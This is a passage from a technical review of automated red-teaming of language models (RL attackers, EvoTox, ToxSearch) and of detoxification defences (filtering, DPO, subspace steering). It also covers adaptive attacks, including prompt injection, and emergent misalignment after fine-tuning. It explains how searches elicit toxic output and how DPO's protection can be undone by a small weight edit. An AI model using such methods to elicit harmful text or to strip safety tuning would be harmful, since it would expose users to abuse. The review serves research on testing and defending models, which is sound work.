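The researchers then used these results to generate more effective questions in three ways. The first was to put five earlier questions at the top of the list as examples. The chance of choosing a question x with answer y was proportional to

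exp(r(x, y) / T),

where r(x, y) is the classifier's probability that the answer is offensive and T was 0.1. A question whose answer scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one whose answer scored 0.1.

The second way was supervised learning, in which the attacking model trained on the questions that had already led to offensive answers. The third was reinforcement learning, which started from the supervised model and gave it the reward

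−log(1 − r(x, y))

for each question. An answer with a score of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.7, and one with a score of 0.99 earns 4.6.

A model trained on this reward alone could simply repeat its most successful question forever. Perez and colleagues therefore minimised a combination of two losses,

α × (divergence from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss),

where the divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A smaller α lets the model move further away in pursuit of reward.

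### Success and diversity

The next table shows each method's results. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each question overlaps with that of the others, so a higher value means less variety. The human questions are conversation openers from the dataset by Xu and colleagues.

| Source of the questions | Offensive answers | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
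| List with successful examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human attackers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The success rate rose with each step, but the questions became less varied. At α = 0.3, 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The model had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, which often led to an answer that the classifier flagged. The 42.3% success rate therefore comes largely from repeated use of one weakness. A developer who fixed only that weakness might see the rate fall sharply while most of the failures behind the original 3.7% remained.

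Variety doesn't always fall, though. A much smaller attacking model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 13.4% when the researchers chose its examples almost entirely from the most successful questions. It also had a better Self-BLEU, 33.7, than any method in the table. However, 36.1% of its questions were offensive, compared with 4.8% when it continued a simple list, so the attack looked less like ordinary conversation.

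The comparison understates how well people can elicit offensive answers, because it used only the opening questions of longer attacks, which people had written for other chatbots. Even so, the automated search found failures that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive answers, 37 didn't appear in the human dataset.

Perez and colleagues also had the attacking model hold whole conversations with the target. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as a conversation went on, because one offensive reply made another more likely. They recommend ending such conversations early.

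*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* blames the narrow range of questions on training that gives the attacking model too little reason to explore. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, address this by rewarding novelty as well as harm. The idea comes from curiosity-driven exploration, a technique for making programs try things they haven't tried before. In simplified form, the reward becomes

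r(x, y) + λ n(x),

where n(x) measures how different the question is from earlier ones and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. Another question about invisibility, with a harm score of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1, earns 0.95. A new kind of question with a harm score of only 0.7 and a novelty of 0.8 earns 1.1, so the model has a reason to move on.

Hong and colleagues report that their method covers a wider range of test cases than earlier methods and is at least as effective. The usefulness of that wider range depends on how a program measures novelty. A measure that only compares words would count a thorough rewording of the invisibility question as new, although both versions expose the same weakness.

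### EvoTox

An evolutionary search makes variations of a prompt, scores the answers and keeps the best prompt as the starting point for the next round. It doesn't require training the attacking model. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoTox, a program that works this way.

EvoTox starts with a question from HarmfulQA, a collection of about 1,900 questions that could lead to harmful answers. One example is how number theory could help someone break through a firewall. In each round, a language model writes five new versions of the current question, meant to draw racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic answers. The target model answers each version in a separate conversation. Perspective API scores each answer in six categories, such as insult and threat, and EvoTox uses the highest of the six scores. The highest-scoring new version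 replaces the current question if it scores at least as high. The search stops after ten rounds, or 50 tests.

Corbo and colleagues tried four variants. One also gave the rewriting model the last answer's toxicity score. Another halved any score above 0.35, to steer the search from prompts that already worked towards new ones. Neither was significantly better than the basic version in most comparisons, although both reached higher maximum scores. A version that also included the history of earlier attempts usually did worse.

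The four targets were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. All had safety tuning, so the experiment can't show how much that tuning helped. The only model without it, an uncensored version of Vicuna, was used only to rewrite prompts. Its rewrites were more effective attacks than those the safety-tuned models wrote against themselves. Using a larger model to rewrite prompts didn't necessarily make the attacks more effective.

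EvoTox found more toxic answers than every method it was compared with when each had the same number of tests. Corbo and colleagues repeated every search 100 times and calculated the effect size Â, the probability that a randomly chosen EvoTox run beats a randomly chosen run of the other method, with ties counting as half. Â was above 0.9 in every comparison.

Most of the baselines weren't designed to produce toxicity, however. Random search picked questions from HarmfulQA. Two others drew on lists of harmful requests, and a fourth used 80 known jailbreak templates, which occasionally reached higher scores than EvoTox. The fifth, AutoDAN, is an evolutionary search for prompts that the model won't refuse. It was the best at avoiding refusals, but the answers it obtained were much less toxic. A polite answer to a dangerous question counts as a success for AutoDAN but not for EvoTox. A fairer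 baseline would have used another search method to maximise the same toxicity score.

Corbo and colleagues also counted how many of the winning prompts came from each of the five aims. Racist and homophobic aims produced the most, with shares of up to about 32% and 30%, compared with the 20% expected if all five were equally effective. They conclude that racism and homophobia are the models' most common weaknesses. The result could also arise because Perspective API gives higher scores to text that mentions minorities, as its early versions did even when the text was harmless.

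To test whether EvoTox's prompts read like normal language, 81 people compared their fluency with that of other prompts, in pairs. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values favour EvoTox, its prompts scored 0.50 against jailbreak templates, 0.13 against AutoDAN's prompts and −0.14 against the original questions. Raters agreed with each other only slightly in the last two comparisons.

Another 30 raters, all psychologists or psychotherapists, judged the toxicity of 60 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to the original questions averaged 1.6, and those from the final round of EvoTox averaged 4.5, between "very" and "extremely" toxic.

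### ToxSearch

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, November 2025) searches with many prompts at once instead of one. The program starts with 100 questions from HarmfulQA and a related collection, then runs for 50 rounds. Llama 3.1 8B both writes the prompts and answers them, and Perspective API scores the answers for general toxicity.

In each round, the program picks two or three parent prompts and changes them with 12 operators. Ten work on one parent, for instance by replacing a word with its opposite, adding typing errors or translating the prompt into Hindi and back. The other two combine a pair of parents. Prompts that score at least 70% of the best score so far become the elite, and the program removes those at 3% or below. An earlier version with a fixed number of prompts quickly settled on a single topic and found no toxic answers.

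On average, every operator made the score worse. The search progresses because it keeps the rare improvements. Shelar and Desell recommend small changes of wording, which produced fewer invalid prompts than most of the other operators. Replacing a word with its opposite, for instance, produced an elite prompt in 6.3% of attempts and an invalid one in 4.8%. However, an operator taken from EvoTox, which gives the writing model the ten best prompts with their scores, had the highest elite rate, 8.3%, even though 44% of its attempts were invalid. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the 66 pairwise differences in elite rate was statistically significant, and it did not involve this operator.

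Shelar and Desell then gave 437 elite prompts to six other models, once each.

| Model | Mean toxicity score | Change from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | −30% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | −39% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | −45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | −45% |
| Llama 3.2, first result | 0.193 | −44% |
| Llama 3.2, second result | 0.158 | −54% |

The paper describes this as a drop of roughly half on most models. It attributes both Llama 3.2 results to the 1-billion-parameter version but also names the 3-billion version as the most resistant, so the lower score probably belongs to the 3-billion version. That version refused or otherwise gave no valid answer to 43.9% of the prompts. The paper's conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family doesn't match these figures.

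Some of the drop may come from chance rather than the change of model, because ToxSearch tests each prompt only once and the model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the answers to a prompt score 0.2 half of the time and 0.4 the other half. If the search keeps the prompt only after a score of 0.4, the recorded score is 0.4, but repeated tests on the same model would average 0.3, a fall of 25% without any transfer. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to retest the elite prompts on Llama 3.1 8B before comparing it with other models.

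The scores are also low for a study of toxic output. The elite prompts scored between 0.28 and 0.60 on the source model, and the highest score on any other model was 0.543. At the usual threshold of 0.5, most of these answers would not count as toxic.

### When a search finds the classifier's mistakes

A search for the highest toxicity score favours both toxic answers and answers that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. So the classifier can be accurate on typical answers and still be wrong about many of the answers that the search selects.

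Suppose a model never produces toxic text, but the classifier wrongly flags 2% of its answers. If the answers are independent, a search with 50 tests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.98^50 is about 0.64. An evolutionary search makes this worse because it then writes variations of the prompt that caused the false alarm. If the classifier reacts to the name of a minority, for example, later prompts will tend to mention that minority too. Jones and colleagues ran into this kind of failure when they used a neural classifier with ARCA.

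The same risk exists in reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues report that their classifier correctly classified 84.5% of human-labelled test messages, and warn that a flawed classifier should be used only to suggest candidates for people to check. One of the flagged answers was that invisibility would be useful for spying on other people. Some readers would call that unsafe, but it isn't abusive. The 42.3% success rate therefore measures how often the search elicited answers that counted as offensive under the classifier's broad criteria, and the share of abusive answers could be much lower.

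Among the automated searches, EvoTox is the best checked, because people rated the answers it selected. They gave an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, so the search probably didn't collect mainly false alarms. However, they rated only 30 selected answers, and all the raters were Western European. They also compared EvoTox only with the original questions, so their ratings don't confirm its lead over AutoDAN or the jailbreak templates.

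These ratings also suggest that Perspective API scores some abuse too low. In preliminary runs, EvoTox's average score levelled off at about 0.35, which most studies would count as non-toxic. Unless the rated answers scored far above that average, Perspective API was missing abuse that the experts considered severe. ToxSearch's low-scoring answers could contain similar abuse, or they could be civil answers about unpleasant subjects. Shelar and Desell report no human ratings that would show which.

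### What readable prompts add

Readable prompts provide evidence about failures that users could run into. The strongest evidence comes from the simple list of questions by Perez and colleagues, because most were harmless small talk and none were found by searching for offensive answers. Prompts from EvoTox and ToxSearch are readable but less ordinary. One ToxSearch example is a question about how a rich person could exploit the culture of marginalised communities without facing criticism. Toxic answers to such questions are better evidence of what hostile users could elicit than of what typical users would see.

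Developers can also learn more easily from a failure when they can understand the prompt that caused it. Perez and colleagues grouped the questions that had led to offensive answers and found that the chatbot tended to accept a bad premise, such as a day without rules or consequences. They suggested adding examples of speakers rejecting such premises to the chatbot's training data or prompt. They also found 546 copies of one of the chatbot's offensive jokes in its training data, which a developer could delete. The nonsensical trigger that Wallace and colleagues found for GPT-2 gave no similar clue about what to fix until other researchers analysed it word by word.

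These methods also work without access to the model's weights. Corbo and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V3 through its public interface, as they would have attacked a closed model. The March 2025 version they attacked was the newest target in any of these experiments, so the results don't show how well such searches would work on the leading chatbots of 2026.

Token searches are still better for showing how precisely an attacker can control a model, because they can target an exact output sentence and use inputs that no person or language model would write. A search limited to fluent questions, most of them close to a starting question, leaves out nearly all possible inputs.

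### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The percentages in this section measure different things. Anthropic's 35% is the share of whole conversations that the attackers themselves considered successful, with two responses to choose from at each turn. Perez and colleagues count single answers to single questions. EvoTox reports the best score from 50 tests, and a ToxSearch run can generate between about 1,100 and 1,800 new prompts.

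Giving attacks different numbers of tries can reverse their ranking. The simple list of questions had a success rate of 3.7% per question, compared with 42.3% for reinforcement learning. But with 50 independent tries, EvoTox's budget, the simple list would get at least one flagged answer about 85% of the time. Comparing that figure with the 42.3% would make this untrained attacker look twice as good as reinforcement learning.

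The reported number of tries can also leave out most of the work. Each question from the reinforcement learning model needed only one test, but that model had first learned from the results of half a million other tests, and its training required still more. A company that tests one chatbot many times may find this worthwhile, but an attacker whose account will be blocked after 20 abusive messages can't train a model this way unless questions developed on one chatbot also work on another.

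To rank two attacks, researchers would have to run them on the same target with the same judge and count every answer the target gives, including those used for training. Corbo and colleagues gave all their methods the same number of tests, which is fairer than most comparisons in this field. But EvoTox also needs a second language model to rewrite the prompts, which added 22% to the running time on Mistral, 27% on Llama 3 and 35% on Vicuna.

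## Experiments on defences

To compare attacks, researchers keep the model the same and change the attack. To test a defence, they do the opposite and give the same prompts, or run the same attack, on a model with and without the defence. Defences act at different points:

- on the training data, when a developer removes or rewrites toxic text before a model learns from it
- through further training, when a developer adjusts the weights of a finished model
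- on internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text
- during decoding, when a program shifts the probabilities of the next token away from toxic words
- on the input or output, when a separate classifier filters what goes into the model or comes out of it.

### Three defences on one model

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, compared three kinds of defence in 2021. All were applied to the same design of undefended 1.4-billion-parameter model, normally trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

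For the training-data defence, the researchers removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold, then trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

The decoding defence was PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models). It uses a small classifier that predicts toxicity from the model's activations. As the model generates text, PPLM nudges the activations towards lower predicted toxicity while keeping the next-token probabilities close to their original values.

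For the output filter, a program generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score. The researchers trained a separate classifier for the filter so that Perspective API wouldn't both filter and grade the output.

They measured the effect with RealToxicityPrompts and 25 continuations per prompt.

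| Defence | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.47 | 87% | 44% |
| Training-data filter (0.05) | 0.47 | 0.33 | 41% | 17% |
| PPLM | 0.66 | 0.37 | 76% | 25% |
| Output filter | 0.42 | 0.25 | 31% | 5% |
| Training-data and output filters | 0.28 | 0.20 | 8% | 1% |
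| All three | 0.25 | 0.18 | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than the strictest training-data filter and needed no new language model, though it could require generating four times as much text. Adding PPLM to the two filters barely helped.

### Human ratings of the remaining high scores

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. The raters also saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. Their ratings confirmed that the defences worked, and settings with lower automatic toxicity scores generally had lower human scores.

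The agreement did not hold for the highest scores. Raters found far fewer of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the defences became stronger. With the strongest defences, most of the texts that Perspective API scored as likely to be toxic were false positives.

Many of the texts wrongly flagged as toxic mentioned a minority. With the strictest training-data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Once the toxicity probability is down to 1%, lowering it further may only teach the model to avoid such words. Welbl and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether people would judge the output less toxic if automatic scores fell further.

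### What filtering cost

The researchers measured how much the defences weakened the model using language-modelling loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. With the strictest training-data filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had about the same loss as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. However, raters found its continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

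Filtering raised the loss more for text about minorities. Without filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss increased the most.

Filtering also increased the loss on text by minorities. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reached a similar conclusion with other detoxification methods. It also notes that part of the increase in loss on tweets probably came from training the defences on online comments, which are a different kind of text.

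An output filter can seem fair by this measure when it isn't. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's samples, it can't raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than

−ln(ε) / n.

For a filter that accepts one sample in ten and a document of 100 tokens, the change in loss is only 0.023. A filter could therefore block every text about women and hardly change the average loss. This means a small difference in loss between groups doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

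### What preference training leaves in place

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method of further training. It uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For a prompt x with preferred continuation y⁺ and rejected continuation y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

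Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. β controls how much weight training gives to departures from the original model.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic and then looked at what had changed inside it. They made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences, each with an ordinary GPT-2 continuation as the preferred text and one that PPLM had steered towards toxicity as the rejected text. On the 1,199 "challenge" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective API score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

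Part of each layer in GPT-2 is a feed-forward block, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations x:

Σ_i m_i v_i, with m_i = f(k_i · x).

Each neuron consists of a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current text, and the value determines which tokens the neuron makes more probable. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to find a direction associated with toxicity, then selected the 128 value vectors closest to it. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults.

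DPO left these vectors, which promoted toxic words, practically unchanged. It changed all the model's weights only slightly, but together the small changes shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less.

To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons respond to more text. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before this change.

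In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, corrected part of this account. In each pre-DPO model, they set the toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, this change should have removed most of the toxicity. They then did the same with all the neurons that DPO had shifted away from the toxic direction, a much larger set. The table gives the average score from the open classifier Detoxify on the same 1,199 prompts.

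| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | All neurons shifted away from toxicity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The larger set, slightly more than half of all neurons in these blocks, reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and a little less in the other two. It included neurons that pushed away from toxicity and became more active.

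The two results are compatible, because amplifying seven neurons can be enough to restore toxic output even if reducing their activation was only a small part of what DPO did.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, explain why deleting the toxic neurons isn't enough either. When they switched off the 500 most toxic vectors, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. The remaining vectors can combine to replace the deleted ones. For example, a developer might delete the vector that points in the toxic direction, (1, 0). If the model still has the vectors (0, 1) and (−1, 1), subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 0) again.

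A low toxicity score after DPO is therefore no evidence that the model has lost the ability to write toxic text. DPO protects the model by keeping its activations away from certain regions, so an attack succeeds if it moves them back. Anyone with the weights can do this with a small edit. An attacker who can only write prompts has a harder task, and Lee and colleagues didn't search for prompts that have the same effect. They suggest that their finding explains jailbreaks, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

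### Removing a toxic subspace

If toxicity is spread over many vectors, a defence could suppress a whole set of directions, called a subspace. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this while the model is running, without changing its weights.

The researchers first had the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with a classifier. To find the tokens responsible, they removed one token at a time and checked whether the score fell by at least 0.5. For each such token, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the activations in the last layer, which gives the direction that makes the token more probable. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to reduce these gradients to their main directions.

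During generation, the defence replaces the last layer's activations h with

h − βPh,

where Ph is the part of h that lies in the toxic subspace and β sets how much of it to remove. With h = (4, 3), a toxic direction of (1, 0) and β = 0.5, the result is (2, 3).

Singh and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, DETOX and EigenShift, which edit a model's weights. The table shows the average Detoxify score on the challenge prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

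| Model | No defence | Subspace intervention | DETOX | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4 (7.7) | 31.4 (9.2) | 34.8 (8.9) | 34.6 (11.6) |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 39.3 (9.0) | 25.9 (12.2) | 28.7 (10.5) | 24.6 (13.2) |
| GPT-J | 50.9 (13.4) | 36.2 (15.3) | 42.3 (16.0) | 44.8 (25.5) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 (30.0) | 53.9 (30.2) | 24.5 (33.5) | 54.9 (30.0) |

The intervention cut toxicity by 38% on Mistral 7B. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension stayed the same, but perplexity rose by 19%, and by 36% on the fine-tuned version. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that toxicity fell without an increase in perplexity. A version that intervened only when a classifier predicted a toxic token did better on Mistral 7B, with a toxicity of 28.6 and a perplexity of 8.6.

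The intervention had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, which the paper attributes to the model's small size. But DETOX more than halved the same model's toxicity, so the model wasn't too small to detoxify. A simpler explanation is that the "toxic subspace" was the entire space, since the paper states that it used 1,024 directions and GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 entries. The defence would then shrink all the activations by the same proportion, which doesn't change the most probable token.

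No attacker took part in this experiment. The 1,199 prompts are difficult, but they are public and fixed, and the prompts used to define the subspace came from the same dataset. The experiment therefore measures the model's tendency to produce toxic text, not its resistance to attack. Duan and colleagues motivate their own subspace method, GLOSS, by noting that safety-tuned models are vulnerable to attack, and they also evaluate it on fixed prompt sets, RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts.

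### Toxic text in pretraining

Removing toxic text from the training data may make later defences less effective. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the total.

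Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts share directions. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

If toxicity and a harmless concept have an entanglement of 0.8, removing the toxic direction also shrinks the harmless concept's vector to 0.6 of its length. With an entanglement of 0.4, about 0.92 would remain. Li and colleagues found that rare concepts were more entangled than common ones in a very small model trained on artificial sequences. They expected a model that had seen more toxic text to have a less entangled direction for toxicity, which a defence could suppress with less damage.

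The experiment tested this with inference-time intervention, which shifts the output of 30 of the model's components away from the toxic direction during generation. The table shows Perspective API toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the language-modelling loss.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
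| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With steering of the same strength, it was less toxic, but the steering also damaged it more, so it is fairer to compare results with a similar loss. The clean model under strong steering and the toxic-data model under medium steering had about the same loss. At those strengths, the toxic-data model scored less than half as high as the clean model on ToxiGen but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts.

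DPO provides clearer support, as it lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score to 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the model with 10% toxic data, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% toxic text. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic text by experiment, since it may differ for larger models.

Unlike most detoxification studies, this one included an attack. The researchers ran GCG on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with toxic data. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%.

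Steering made the attack much less successful, but the evidence that toxic data helped is weak. The difference between 46% and 38.5% is 15 requests out of 200, which could easily be chance. With strong steering, the model trained on toxic data also had a loss of 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so it may have given fewer harmful answers partly because it had become worse at answering anything. Even at the lower rate, GCG succeeded on more than a third of the requests.

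### When the attacker adapts

GCG is a general-purpose attack, but a real attacker may know which defence a model has and use an adaptive attack, which takes that defence into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks with large resources against 12 recent defences. Some defences aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful output. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes for another person.

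Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them. Against adaptive attackers, the rate exceeded 90% for most of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automatic judge don't explain the increase.

Nasr and colleagues blame the way the original papers tested the defences. Many used a fixed list of known attack prompts, and others used a general-purpose search with a small budget. A defence can block every prompt on a list without removing the weakness the prompts exploit. Suppose a defence stops 99 of 100 known prompts, but one in ten newly written prompts gets through. The published attack success rate would be 1%, but an attacker who tried 30 new prompts would have a 96% chance of at least one success if the tries were independent.

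The 90% figure doesn't apply to the toxicity defences above, because Nasr and colleagues studied other defences and other harms. They also warn that their success rates aren't comparable even among the 12 defences they tested. But their criticism of how defences are tested applies even more strongly here, because the DPO and subspace experiments used no attack, only prompts collected in 2020.

A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Few people who want a chatbot to swear at them will try that hard. The output filter that Welbl and colleagues tested would protect ordinary users from a lot of abuse even if an expert could get past it. But its developers could claim only that it lowers toxicity in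 ordinary use, not that it makes the model robust.

### Losing safety through further fine-tuning

A customer can also weaken a model's safety tuning without attacking it. Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that this can degrade its safety even when the data are harmless, though less than when they are malicious. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke abusive language, stereotypes or harmful advice, and had a language model score the worst of ten responses to each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71. Fine-tuning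 on programming tasks with insecure code raised it to 0.39. Retraining on correct answers and secure code lowered these scores only to 0.43 and 0.24, respectively, although the largest trivia model recovered better than the smaller ones, from 0.80 to 0.18. A toxicity test therefore applies only to the version of the model tested, and a company that fine-tunes a model needs to test it again.

### What a fair comparison needs

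Defences can be ranked only if they protect the same base model. Singh and colleagues report that their own method had the lowest toxicity on Mistral 7B and GPT-J, while EigenShift had the lowest on the fine-tuned Mistral and DETOX had the lowest on GPT-2 Medium. A paper that tested only one of these models could have found any of the three methods to be the best, depending on the model. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) notes that most of the methods it compares were built around GPT-2 and had no working version for the other models it studied.

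Methods that involve further training also need a control in which the model is trained on the same amount of ordinary text. *UniDetox* (2025) trains models on text generated to make them less toxic, and it reduced the toxicity of OPT, Falcon and Llama 2 models more than the methods it was compared with. However, training on text sampled from GPT-2 XL without any special selection also lowered their toxicity to some extent. Researchers need the control to show what the detoxifying text contributes.

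The attacker should have the same budget against each defence, counted in queries to the defended model. Researchers also have to run the attack on the defended model itself. If they only replay prompts found on the undefended model, a defence can seem effective just because it happens to break those particular prompts. A defence can also make successful inputs harder to find without removing them, so a known-solution test on the defended model would help to interpret a low success rate.

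Researchers then need to check that the model is still useful, because a model that produces gibberish is rarely toxic. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) examined a method that changes selected weights to suppress particular unsafe behaviours, and found that some apparent improvements occurred because the output had degenerated into gibberish. The method worked reliably only for some models and languages, and often did worse when suppressing several behaviours at once. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) trains models on detoxified text and uses a broader set of measures. It tests kinds of toxicity that the method targeted and kinds that it didn't, and measures the models' accuracy on other tasks.

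The choice of judge can also make a defence look more effective than it is. *DSCD* (2025) reports that its decoding method scored lower when GPT-4o judged the output than when a smaller classifier did. It explains that the smaller classifier mostly recognised particular words, so it could pass harmful text that avoided them.

Finally, researchers have to count needless refusals, because a chatbot that refuses every request will never produce toxic text. Suppose one defence lowers an attack's success rate to 10% and refuses one harmless request in 1,000, while another lowers the rate to 5% but refuses one in 20, which is 50 times as many. Many filters have an adjustable threshold, so researchers can set both defences to refuse the same share of harmless requests and compare the attack success rates. The harmless requests should include plenty that mention minorities or use African-American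 English, because a filter with a low overall refusal rate could still refuse these far more often than others.

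## What a low success rate implies about the worst case

Even if a defence leaves only one toxic answer in a thousand, or none in the whole test, the number of toxic answers in use will depend on how many answers the model writes and who chooses the prompts.

### From one answer to many

If each answer has a probability p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic answer in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, this is about 2.5% for 25 tries and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The standard protocol for RealToxicityPrompts uses 25 tries, so a model with this risk on every prompt would look almost perfectly safe, but a user who sent one of the prompts 10,000 times would almost certainly get a toxic answer.

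When pk is small, the formula gives roughly pk, but this approximation fails as pk approaches 1. Angell and colleagues use it for a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and get a probability of 1. The average is one harmful output a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is only 63%, because some days have two or more.

Prompts differ in risk, and an average doesn't show how much. Suppose two models each give toxic answers 0.1% of the time on a set of 1,000 prompts. The first has a 0.1% risk on every prompt. The second gives a toxic answer every time on one prompt and never on the other 999. An attacker who knows the worst prompt needs about 700 tries for an even chance of success against the first model, but only one try to succeed against the second. The riskiest prompt is at least as risky as the average, so an accurate average gives a lower limit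 on the worst case but not an upper limit.

### What a clean test rules out

A test with no toxic outputs doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

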